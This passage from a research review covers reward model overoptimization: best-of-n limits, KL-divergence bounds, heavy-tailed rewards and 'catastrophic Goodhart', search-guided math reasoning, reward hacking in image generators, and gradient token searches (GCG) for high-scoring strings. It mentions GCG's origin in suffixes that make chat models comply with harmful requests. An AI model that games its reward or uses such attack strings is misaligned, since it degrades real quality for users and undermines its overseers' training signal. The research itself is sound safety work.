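Beirami and colleagues derived the exact probability that best-of-n returns a response y when no two responses tie. It is

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the initial probability of all responses that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the same sum without y. Since neither number exceeds 1, the difference is at most n times F(y) − F⁻(y), which is n times the initial probability of y. There is also a quicker way to see this. Best-of-n can return only what it has drawn, and the chance of drawing something at least once in n attempts is at most n times its chance in one. The same cap applies to any set of responses.

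If the terrible responses again have a combined initial probability of one in a billion, best-of-60,000 returns one at most 0.006% of the time, even if the reward model prefers them to everything else. If each is ten standard deviations worse than the response it displaces, the average gold reward falls by at most 0.0006 standard deviations. To lower the average by a visible 0.1, they would have to be about 1,700 standard deviations worse. An experiment on 1,000 such prompts would have about a 6% chance of returning even one of these responses. n would have to exceed 100 million, a KL divergence of about 17 nats, for them to make up a tenth of the output.

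The cap also limits how much the reward model's ordinary errors can grow. Let ε² be its mean squared error on the initial policy's responses. Best-of-n multiplies that by at most n, so the average error on the responses it returns is at most √(n·ε²). Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used this term in a guarantee and proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the loss does grow at this rate in some cases. In their worst cases, the errors are on responses with a small initial probability, which best-of-n begins to draw only when n is fairly large. They warn that it may be impossible to know at what n the damage starts, especially for a single prompt.

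Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured error differently, as the rate at which the reward model misorders two responses from the initial policy. Best-of-n's true win rate against the initial policy then falls short of its apparent win rate by at most n times this error rate. This guarantee is weak in practice, because if the reward model misorders one pair in ten, the bound rules nothing out once n reaches 10. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad a failure is, since a slightly worse response and complete garbage count as the same loss.

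Sriraman and Block proposed a variant that draws n responses and returns a random one from the top n/M. This caps the increase in any response's probability at about a factor of M, however large n becomes, so extra samples stop adding risk.

### What a KL budget allows

Reinforcement learning has no such cap. It can multiply a response's probability by any factor, and the KL divergence restricts it only loosely. If a set of responses has initial probability p and the trained policy gives it probability q, the divergence is at least

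q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If the same terrible responses have a probability p of one in a billion under the initial policy, a policy 10 nats away can give them 52% of the time. Best-of-60,000 sampling is also 10 nats away, but it can give them at most 0.006% of the time. A low KL is therefore no evidence that a trained policy avoids such responses. If it does avoid them, this is more likely because training never sampled one, as we would expect from how policy gradients work.

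Plotting against KL also makes a reinforcement learning curve look smoother. Suppose a run finds a bad response with an initial probability of e⁻²⁰, and within a few dozen updates the policy goes from almost never giving it to always giving it. The gold reward falls abruptly when plotted against training steps, but almost linearly over 20 nats when plotted against KL, because the divergence grows nearly in proportion to how often the policy gives the response.

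A KL budget does limit the average reward when rewards have light tails. Suppose rewards under the initial policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Among all distributions within D nats of it, the one with the highest mean is the same bell curve moved upward. Moving it by δ costs δ²/(2σ²) nats, so the largest possible gain is

δ = σ√(2D)

At 10 nats this is √20, or about 4.5 standard deviations.

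Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same bound for every policy, whether it comes from training or from selection, provided that the reward is sub-Gaussian. This means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for every positive λ:

gain ≤ D/λ + λσ²/2

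The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2D)/σ, where it equals σ√(2D). A better algorithm cannot exceed this limit. Best-of-60,000 already comes close, since the highest of 60,000 normal draws averages about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean.

Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL for both methods, as this bound would suggest, although a straight line fitted their best-of-n scores poorly. If the tails had been much heavier, with a 1/t² chance of a proxy reward above t, the average best-of-n score would have grown with the square root of n, from 2 for a single sample to more than 400 at n = 60,000. So the proxy rewards appear to have had light tails, at least as far out as sampling could reach.

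The bound works in both directions, so a gold reward with normal tails cannot fall by more than 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats, or 1.4 at 1 nat. That rules out a collapse at very small distances but still permits a steep decline. The bound also assumes that the tail stays normal among responses too rare to have been sampled. With 60,000 draws, an experiment can check this only to a little over four standard deviations. A normal distribution puts the worst one-in-a-billion responses about 6 standard deviations below average. If they are instead 60 below, the bound fails, and no experiment of this size would reveal it.

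### Heavy tails: near in KL and hard to find

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward under the initial policy has a heavy tail and a finite mean, limiting the KL divergence doesn't limit the average reward, because there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

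Their construction is simple. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses that score above it to c/t, for some constant c. Leave the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. Those responses score at least t, so the average rises by roughly c or more. The cost is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t))

nats. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model that writes one token at a time can reproduce any distribution over finished texts.

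Suppose the reward X satisfies P(X > t) = 1/t² for t above 1. The average reward is then 2, and responses that score above 1,000 have an average score of 2,000 and an initial probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to 0.5% adds about 0.005 × 2,000 = 10 to the average reward. This contributes 0.005 × log 5,000, or 0.043 nats, to the divergence. Subtracting about 0.005 because all other responses become slightly less likely leaves about 0.04 nats. Each row of this table gives another way to gain the same 10 points.

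| Responses favoured | Initial probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Average draws to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.26 | 10,000 |
| Score above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.5% | 0.04 | 1 million |
| Score above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.0005% | 0.00007 | 1 trillion |

Further down the table, the policies are closer to the initial policy in KL, but the responses they favour are harder to find. A training run with ten million samples from the initial policy would include about ten of the responses in the second row and almost certainly none of those in the third. A policy can therefore be close to the initial policy in KL even when a method that has to find its favoured responses by sampling cannot reach it.

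Best-of-n can match the second row's 0.5% by drawing 5,000 responses each time, but its KL divergence is then 7.5 nats instead of 0.04. The divergence is larger because best-of-n also changes which ordinary responses it returns.

Huang and colleagues use a measure that reflects the danger. It is the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the initial policy, averaged over the new policy's responses. It is about 26 in every row of the table, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Their alternative to best-of-n penalizes a quantity based on this ratio, and they proved that its guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows.

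These numbers don't measure whether the favoured responses are any good. If the extreme scores reflect real quality, the 10 points are a real improvement for a small change in the policy. If they are errors, the gold reward does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while true quality stays at the initial policy's level.

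They are cautious about how likely this is, because the low-KL policies are one family among many that score well, and the outcome depends on the course of training. A bounded reward also prevents the problem. To see what tails real reward models have, they scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the distribution of Starling's scores was harder to classify, while that of a smaller reward model's scores again looked normal. A gradient-guided token search also found no rewards large enough to produce the effect. However, 16,000 samples provide little evidence about responses with a probability of one in a billion.

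### When errors depend on quality

Unlike the results about heavy tails and KL, the reassuring results about light tails depend on an assumption about how errors relate to quality. Suppose the proxy reward is V + X, where V is the gold reward and X is the error, and V has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues proved that if V and X are independent and both have light tails, the gold reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

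The reason lies in the form of that policy, which multiplies each initial probability by exp((V + X)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This splits into one factor for V and another for X. When the two are independent, the factor for X has no effect on the distribution of V, and the gold reward ends up where it would have been if training had used it directly. (The theorem as stated is slightly too broad. If the error has an exponential tail, the penalized objective has no finite maximum once β is small enough. Normal tails cause no such difficulty.)

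They proved a similar pair of results for a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold and then raises the threshold. This is close to what best-of-n does as n grows. Both results again require the error to be independent of the gold reward. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential, the average gold reward of the remaining responses grows without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the gold reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average returns to its initial value, because nearly all the top scores come from huge errors on responses of ordinary quality.

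Independent errors with light tails therefore produce no overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues observed it with proxy rewards that seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, in that features the proxy overrates may make a response worse. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that better searches would find heavy tails in open models.

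If the size of the proxy's errors depends on the gold reward, selecting for a high proxy reward can lower the gold reward even when no errors are extreme. Suppose the gold reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy matches it exactly except when the gold reward is below −1, where the proxy adds normal noise with standard deviation 2. The errors average zero at every level of gold reward, and their tails are light. The average gold reward is about 1.5 among responses with a proxy reward above 2, but 0.5 among those above 3 and −1.0 among those above 4. About one response in 1,750 has a proxy reward above 4, so best-of-n would show the gold reward rising and then falling well before n = 60,000.

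Kwa and colleagues give a related example, in which the noise affects only responses whose gold reward is within one standard deviation of average. As the threshold rises, the gold reward approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because a very high score is easier to reach from the top of that range than from the middle. In either case the gold reward stops growing, so light tails and unbiased errors are not enough to guarantee improvement.

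El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They proved that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that gold reward and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the gold reward varies more than the error, the gold reward keeps rising in proportion to the threshold, whatever their correlation. A peak in gold reward therefore requires a less regular dependence between them.

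In their second example, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest for the lowest-quality responses. As the threshold rises, the gold reward falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. Tail weight alone therefore doesn't predict the harm well, because the harm also depends heavily on which responses the reward model overrates.

### Telling the explanations apart

In the example with normal noise, sampling can reach the errors, and they do their damage gradually. Reward models may well behave this way near ordinary text. This is compatible with limited search, which concerns the responses that sampling misses. To find out whether the gradual pattern continues, researchers would need a method that finds high-scoring responses regardless of their initial probability, using the same prompts and reward model. If the reward model fails gradually everywhere, the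 gold rewards of these responses should continue the trend between proxy and gold scores in the sampled data. If sampling missed the worst errors, the gold rewards should fall far below that trend. The comparison has to be made at equal proxy reward because equal KL means different things for different methods.

Averaging over prompts could also hide abrupt failures. Suppose the gold reward collapses suddenly on every prompt, but at values of n spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to ten million. The average gold reward would then decline in nearly a straight line against log n. Comparing prompts at a single n would reveal this. If averaging is hiding abrupt failures, some prompts will have collapsed completely while others are unaffected. If errors are gradual, most prompts will have become a little worse. If the worst errors are out of reach, hardly any prompts will have produced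 garbage. The riddle about the sponge doesn't fit any of these patterns neatly, but it is only one prompt.

A curve could also look smooth because the gold model shares the proxy's weaknesses, if sampling is already finding terrible responses that both models rate highly. Human readers, or a grader with a different architecture and training data, could check this by rating the responses that best-of-n selected. If they reject many that the gold model rated highly, sampling was already finding the worst errors and the gold model was missing them. If they largely agree with the gold model, shared weaknesses cannot explain the smoothness.

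A more direct test for reinforcement learning is to make a bad response easier to find while leaving the reward model and its errors unchanged. Researchers could choose a response that the proxy greatly overrates and that ordinary training never produces, then fine-tune the initial policy to give it once in a thousand attempts. If limited search protected the policy before, training should now find the response and the gold reward should collapse.

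## Do stronger searches that still write readable text break reward models sooner?

Best-of-n uses the reward model to score only finished responses. Other methods use it to score each step or token during generation, so they can build a response that best-of-n would almost never sample, even though each piece is ordinary text. Most of the evidence comes from school and competition mathematics, where researchers check the final answer instead of using a gold reward model.

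### How a search uses scores during writing

These searches have to score partial solutions, and they usually use a process reward model to do it. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell and colleagues (2024) trained one by having the language model finish each partial solution several times and recording how often the final answer was right. The score therefore estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer.

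Their beam search starts by sampling, for example, 16 opening steps. It keeps the four with the highest scores, samples four continuations of each, and scores the resulting 16 partial solutions. It repeats this until the solutions end or it reaches 40 rounds. Lookahead search works the same way, except that before scoring a step, the model writes up to k further steps, always choosing the most likely token. The score at the end of those further steps becomes the original step's score. This takes k + 1 times as much computation.

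Monte Carlo tree search can also return to a branch it has explored little. It repeatedly picks a promising partial solution, adds a step, completes the solution, and uses the final score to update the average score for every step along that path.

Selecting at every step is much stronger than selecting once. A search might sample four candidates for each step of a 20-step solution and keep the best. This generates as much text as best-of-4. Best-of-4 can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of 4, and its KL divergence is 0.64 nats. The step-by-step search can raise the probability by a factor of 4 at every step, or 4²⁰ (about a trillion) in total. Its KL divergence is 20 times as large, about 12.7 nats, and best-of-n would need some 900,000 samples to match that. But the search finds a bad response only if the response's earlier steps already score well, so it depends on graded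 scores, as policy-gradient training does.

### On which problems did more search lower accuracy?

Snell and colleagues tested a PaLM 2 model on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with budgets of up to 256 generated solutions. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. They sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-n on the next two levels, and no method made much progress on the hardest.

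They suggested that the scorer's judgments are mostly correct on easy problems, so further selection mainly amplifies the irrelevant features it has learned to reward. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search generally did worst at equal budgets, but this is weaker evidence of exploitation because previewing three steps leaves room for only a quarter as many candidates.

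Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, similarly found that for policies with fewer than 7 billion parameters, best-of-n was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. For a 72-billion-parameter policy, best-of-n was best at every level. Searches using Llama-3.1-8B improved markedly with larger budgets under some process reward models, but under others they did worse than a majority vote among the answers, which uses no reward model. One process reward model led to solutions nearly twice as long as those from a closely related one, possibly because its training examples had longer steps.

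Other comparisons show smaller differences. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, although the two searches generated considerably more text. On average, at least one of the eight samples was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the scorer missed some correct answers. Its scores were also less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps before the end.

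*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) compared step-level beam search with best-of-n at equal numbers of parallel solutions. On MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, beam search scored 72.4% against 75.2% for best-of-n with 16 parallel solutions, and 76.6% against 76.8% with 64. With Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, beam search was slightly ahead at 64. In these tests, beam search did not fall further behind as the number of parallel solutions grew.

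Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that search guided by a process reward model fell furthest behind plain sampling on harder problems. They measured the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. With a single solution, guided search beat plain sampling at every difficulty level. With 32 solutions, it trailed by 12 percentage points on the easiest MATH problems and by 38 to 44 points on the three hardest levels.

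These losses are larger partly because the measure is different. Plain sampling counts as successful if any of its 32 solutions is correct, as if a perfect judge chose among them, so the result does not show that best-of-n with the same scorer would have beaten the search. On a hard problem, few partial solutions are sound, and a search can easily discard all the sound ones, while plain sampling discards nothing. The search also generated eight candidates per step for each solution it kept, so it would look even worse at equal compute.

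### Discarding good work is not the same as finding errors

A search can do worse than best-of-n even if it never finds a response that the scorer greatly overrates. If at each step it has a 2% chance of losing its last sound partial solution, it fails 33% of the time over 20 steps. Joo and Klabjan proved a bound in which the risk compounds this way. Yu and colleagues examined failed searches guided by a model that predicts final success. In 77% to 89% of them, the search had generated at least one sound partial solution at some step and then discarded all the sound ones.

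*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives examples where beam search fails even when it follows the exact value function of a KL-penalized problem, unless the number of beams grows exponentially with the length of the response.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, attribute the harm from wider search to noise in the scores. In their model, one correct candidate competes with n − 1 wrong ones. Its true quality is higher by Δ, and every score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. As n grows, the highest score among the wrong candidates rises, and it overtakes the correct candidate's average score at about

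n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

This is 2.6 candidates if Δ equals σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. Dalal and colleagues expect search to reduce accuracy beyond this point, but that does not follow from the model. If half of all candidates are correct and Δ equals σ, choosing the highest score gives a correct answer 50% of the time with one candidate, 63% with two and 86% with 16. With noise of this kind, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' theorem that independent errors with light tails do not cause overoptimization.

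The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, 5,975 questions, and beam widths from 1 to 4. When a process reward model guided the search, accuracy at width 4 was 3.4 to 8.9 points higher than without search. When the guide was perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is under the model that generated it, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. Accuracy can fall this way only if the guide's errors systematically favour wrong steps, for example because those steps are fluent.

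Joo and Klabjan also tested a remedy for systematic errors. If the scorer makes the same error on similar partial solutions, a beam can fill up with near-copies of one overrated idea. Their method therefore penalizes keeping partial solutions with similar internal representations in the scorer. With Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 64, this raised accuracy on MATH from 66.4% to 70.2%, using the same scorer. The gain suggests that shared errors caused part of the damage, although keeping more varied solutions also protects against ordinary noise.

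### Steering every token with the reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched deliberately for readable responses that a reward model misjudges. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy that reliably writes one kind of response. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences. At each position it takes the five most likely next tokens, scores the partial response with each one added, and picks the token with the highest value of

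reward + α · log(probability)

The second term, weighted by α, keeps the text fluent. To find good responses with low scores, the method starts with an ordinary policy and looks for low rewards instead. (The published formula for this case adds the log-probability term, which would favour unlikely tokens. It should subtract the term to keep the text fluent.) Five choices at each of 100 positions allow about 10⁷⁰ different responses, so the search covers far more text than sampling could while staying close to what the policy would write.

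Pathmanathan and Huang trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on two datasets of safety comparisons, with about 43,000 and 75,000 pairs, and tested the search on 512 examples from each. In one example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. The reward model gave scores of 3.28 and 2.08 to the dataset's two answers, which both describe methods. It gave −1.21 to a refusal with erratic capitals and spelling mistakes. Under the standard preference formula, these scores imply a 96% chance that a person would prefer even the lower-scoring harmful answer to the refusal.

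REFORM found more good responses with low scores than random edits or asking a language model to change particular attributes. It did only about as well as these simpler methods at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the ones that overoptimization exploits. Allowing ten or more tokens at each position uncovered more of these errors but made the text less readable. A response counted as a success if it outscored the preferred response in its pair, so the success rate doesn't measure how extreme the errors were.

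Pathmanathan and Huang enlarged the training data by 10% with corrected examples and retrained the reward models. On average, the new models handled padding, repetition and misspelling better. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Pathmanathan and Huang argued that best-of-n and PPO would not exploit errors of this kind as long as the initial policy does not write text that triggers them. This is the limited-search explanation of the smooth curves, but they did not test it separately.

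### When near-ties go the wrong way

A reward model can also do a lot of damage without any change in the search. In an informal experiment, a researcher had a small language model write solutions to MATH problems and trained a weak reward model to recognize those with correct answers. As best-of-n used more samples, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell. The researcher then replaced the score with

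(1 − ε) · weak score − ε · strong score

where the strong score came from a more capable mathematics model. When the weak model considers two solutions almost equal, this combination prefers the one that the strong model considers worse. A small ε greatly reduced the share of correct answers before it noticeably lowered the weak score.

To see why, suppose the two scores are independent standard normal variables and best-of-n draws 1,000 solutions. With ε = 0, the winner's weak score averages 3.24 and its strong score averages 0. With ε = 0.1, the averages are 3.22 and −0.36, and with ε = 0.3, they are 2.98 and −1.28. For small ε, the weak score falls in proportion to ε², while the strong score falls in proportion to ε.

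All of these solutions are ordinary samples from the same model, so a response can be harmful without being hard to find. The researcher acknowledged that the setup is artificial. It does not show whether a trained reward model would behave this way, or what reinforcement learning against one would do.

### Reward gradients in image generators

Image models allow more direct optimization than language models. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over many small steps, often about 50. Each step is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so if the reward model is also smooth, calculus gives the change in parameters that would raise the finished image's score. The same calculation does not work directly for a language model because it chooses among discrete tokens.

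*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes DRaFT, which scores the final image and passes the gradient back through the generator. AlignProp, a similar method, does the same (*Alignment of Diffusion Models*, 2024). A policy gradient uses only the
scores of the sampled images, whereas these methods also use information about how to change each image to raise its score, so they don't depend on sampling a high-scoring image by chance.

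Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on 45 animal prompts to raise a predicted aesthetic score. Their method, DRaFT, was more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient method that reached a score of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images. The images improved at first, but eventually the model drew nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. When the reward favored images that are hard to compress, the pictures gained strong fine-grained texture but lost recognizable content, and one octopus had more than eight arms. Models trained on human preference scores drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

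*GARDO* (2025) reports that policy-gradient training of image models is also highly prone to reward hacking, and that a KL penalty can prevent the worst cases but often slows learning. According to *Explore or Converge?* (2026), the usual signs are a loss of variety, repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. Direct gradients reach high scores much sooner, but the failures they produce also occur with policy gradients.

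The loss of variety is also weak evidence that an optimizer has found errors in the reward model. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that maximizing the average reward causes this loss even if the reward has no flaws. If one image scores slightly higher than every other, the best policy always draws that image. Clark and colleagues' result is consistent with this argument. They randomly disabled 95% of the units in the aesthetic scorer during training, and the collapse still occurred. The texture that replaced recognizable content is clearer evidence of a faulty reward.

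### Searching over parameters instead of tokens

Evolution strategies make random changes to the model itself. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 copies of a language model in each round and added a little random noise to all the parameters of each copy. Each copy answered by always choosing its most likely token. The researchers then moved the original model's parameters toward the changes that had earned higher rewards.

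They compared this with GRPO on a task that rewarded only length. The closer an answer's length was to that of a short reference answer, the higher the reward, whether or not the answer was right. The table gives averages over repeated training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, leaving out runs that learned to answer in nonsense.

| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
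|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | None |
| Evolution strategies, smaller steps | None | 0.889 | 0.27 | None |
| Evolution strategies, larger steps | None | 0.919 | 0.81 | None |

With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes learned to reply with a few meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies, run without a penalty, reached the highest reward in the table and did not fail this way. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sampling at every token gives GRPO more chances to find a symbol that exploits the reward. Evolution strategies favour parameter settings whose neighbours also score well, which may exclude fragile exploits. Qiu and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation directly.

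So a method that raises the reward further does not always exploit it sooner. The GRPO runs also show that ordinary policy-gradient training can find short garbage. But the comparison covers only four runs per setting and uses a simple length rule, so it does not show how evolution strategies would treat the errors of a learned reward model.

### Earlier failures, but no common scale

For a given amount of generated text, search during writing can start to do harm before best-of-n does. The best evidence is beam search on easy problems, where accuracy fell as the budget grew. It is less clear that quality also falls more steeply as proxy reward rises, because the mathematics experiments compare methods at equal numbers of solutions or parallel paths, not at equal proxy reward. Beam search may find worse responses at a given score, or it may reach high scores with less computation. DRaFT's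 speed advantage leaves the same question open because it reflects how quickly the score rises, not how good people find the images at each score.

Accuracy, like a win rate, also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. Even if a search found catastrophic responses, the accuracy curve could show only that more answers were wrong.

Most of the failures exaggerate what the models already produce, such as repetition, very short solutions and excessive detail. This fits the view that reward models fail gradually near ordinary text. But the language searches all chose among sampled steps or likely tokens, so they could not test whether reward models make much worse errors on text that a language model would almost never write.

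## What do gradient-guided and exhaustive searches over tokens find?

Researchers can search for high-scoring responses regardless of how likely a language model is to write them. They can score every possible response when responses are very short, and follow the reward model's gradients when they are longer. Such searches have found strings that greatly raise a reward model's score but that no policy would plausibly sample. They have also failed against a reward model that ordinary reinforcement learning exploited within 100 steps, so a failed search is weak evidence that a reward model is sound.

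### How a gradient chooses tokens

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The reward is a smooth function of these embeddings, so calculus gives the direction in which changing the embedding at position i would raise the reward fastest. If gᵢ is that gradient, a is the current token's embedding and b is a replacement's, the swap should change the reward by about

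(b − a) · gᵢ

A single backward pass gives the gradients at all positions, which can be used to estimate the effect of every possible token swap. There are about 4.3 million swaps for 133 positions and 32,000 tokens. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) therefore uses them only to make a shortlist, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains. It then runs the model on the shortlisted strings, keeps the best one and repeats.

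The method comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which used it to find suffixes that make chat models comply with harmful requests. Against a reward model, the search can maximize the score directly. It ignores the initial policy's probabilities, so it can reach strings that best-of-n would never draw. But it can miss a string that requires two swaps if each swap alone lowers the score. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this greediness can leave the search at a mediocre string.

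Relaxed continuous search adjusts all positions at once instead of swapping single tokens. Each position holds a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the search changes the weights by following the gradient. A penalty on blending grows during the run and pushes each position toward a single token. But a blend is not text, so a high score may disappear when the blends are replaced with real tokens.

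### The best string for Starling

Kwa and colleagues used a faster version of GCG on Starling 7B-alpha, the reward model whose scores on ordinary responses looked normally distributed. They searched for strings of 133 tokens over 1,000 rounds, which took about eight hours on one H100 GPU. The best string scored 2.24, while responses from Llama 2 7B-chat averaged about −0.33. (The printed calculation subtracts 0.33 from 2.24, but its result is correct only if the average is negative.)

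Llama 2 7B-chat gives this string a log-probability of about −1,340 nats, or 10.1 nats per token. A blind guess among the model's 32,000 tokens would cost 10.4 nats per token, so the string is nearly as improbable as random text. If a policy gave this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, its KL divergence would be

0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats

and its average reward would rise by 0.01 × 2.57, or about 0.026 points. Kwa and colleagues point out that keeping only the highest-scoring ordinary responses would gain far more at the same divergence.

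A KL penalty would therefore protect well against this string. With β = 0.1, the string would need to score about 134 points higher than ordinary responses to receive half of the optimal policy's probability, but it scores only 2.6 points higher.

Starling may have worse errors that the search missed. The search covered only one reward model and a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful optimizer could give better evidence. Token searches have improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed searches that reached a tenth of the loss of the best tuned earlier methods on the neutral task of forcing a model to output random tokens.

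### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the complete response, so the search could not miss any single-token response. The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. They include word fragments, computer code, emoji and many languages, so no chat model would give most of these responses.

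The highest-scoring answers were mostly sensible. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model gave high scores to "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" and "bliss". A 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. Some high-scoring answers were odd, such as ".life", which looks like a piece of code and ranked sixth for the Llama model. But neither model gave its highest scores to meaningless tokens, and code fragments filled much of the bottom of the Llama model's list.

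The worst errors were at the bottom of these two lists, where neutral words for minority groups appeared alongside slurs and words for violence. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words occur disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data. A policy trained to maximize reward would avoid these words.

All ten reward models had a longer tail of high scores than of low ones. In the Gemma model, "LOVE" scored about 7 standard deviations above the average token. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest of 256,000 would be expected to fall about 4.6 standard deviations above the average. "LOVE" was a reasonable answer, so an extreme score is not necessarily an error.

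The reward models made readable mistakes on longer answers. Christian and colleagues also had them score more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items ranks higher. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The reward models' rankings agreed only moderately with the visitors' ranking (average rank correlation 0.29). However, the visitors are not a representative sample, and they answered a slightly different question.

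All ten reward models also gave higher scores to more common words when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and seven did when it asked for the worst. This bias adds errors to the scores of the responses that sampling produces most often.

### What pretraining contributes

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which influences how it scores unfamiliar responses. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026) ran the exhaustive search on 54 prompts. For positive prompts, Gemma reward models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", relatively higher, while Llama reward models favored words about individual achievement, such as "success". The underlying language models differed in the same way. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data,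 and it faded slowly as they added more comparisons.

A proxy and a gold reward model built on the same pretrained network may therefore share some of their errors.

The researchers also found a case where extreme scores belonged to tokens that sampling almost never produces. Any two language models define an implicit reward, which is proportional to

log(π₂(y)/π₁(y))

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to response y. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion earns the same implicit reward as a token that goes from 0.05% to 50%. When the researchers ranked tokens this way, junk that neither model would ever write could receive very large scores. They solved the problem by multiplying each score by the token's average probability under the two models. "Freedom" then came out as the token that Llama favoured most over Gemma, and "Love"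 was close to the opposite end.

### Longer strings with the same search

A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about 66 billion two-token responses, which is already too many to search exhaustively. For longer responses, Christian, Kirk and colleagues used GCG on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model.

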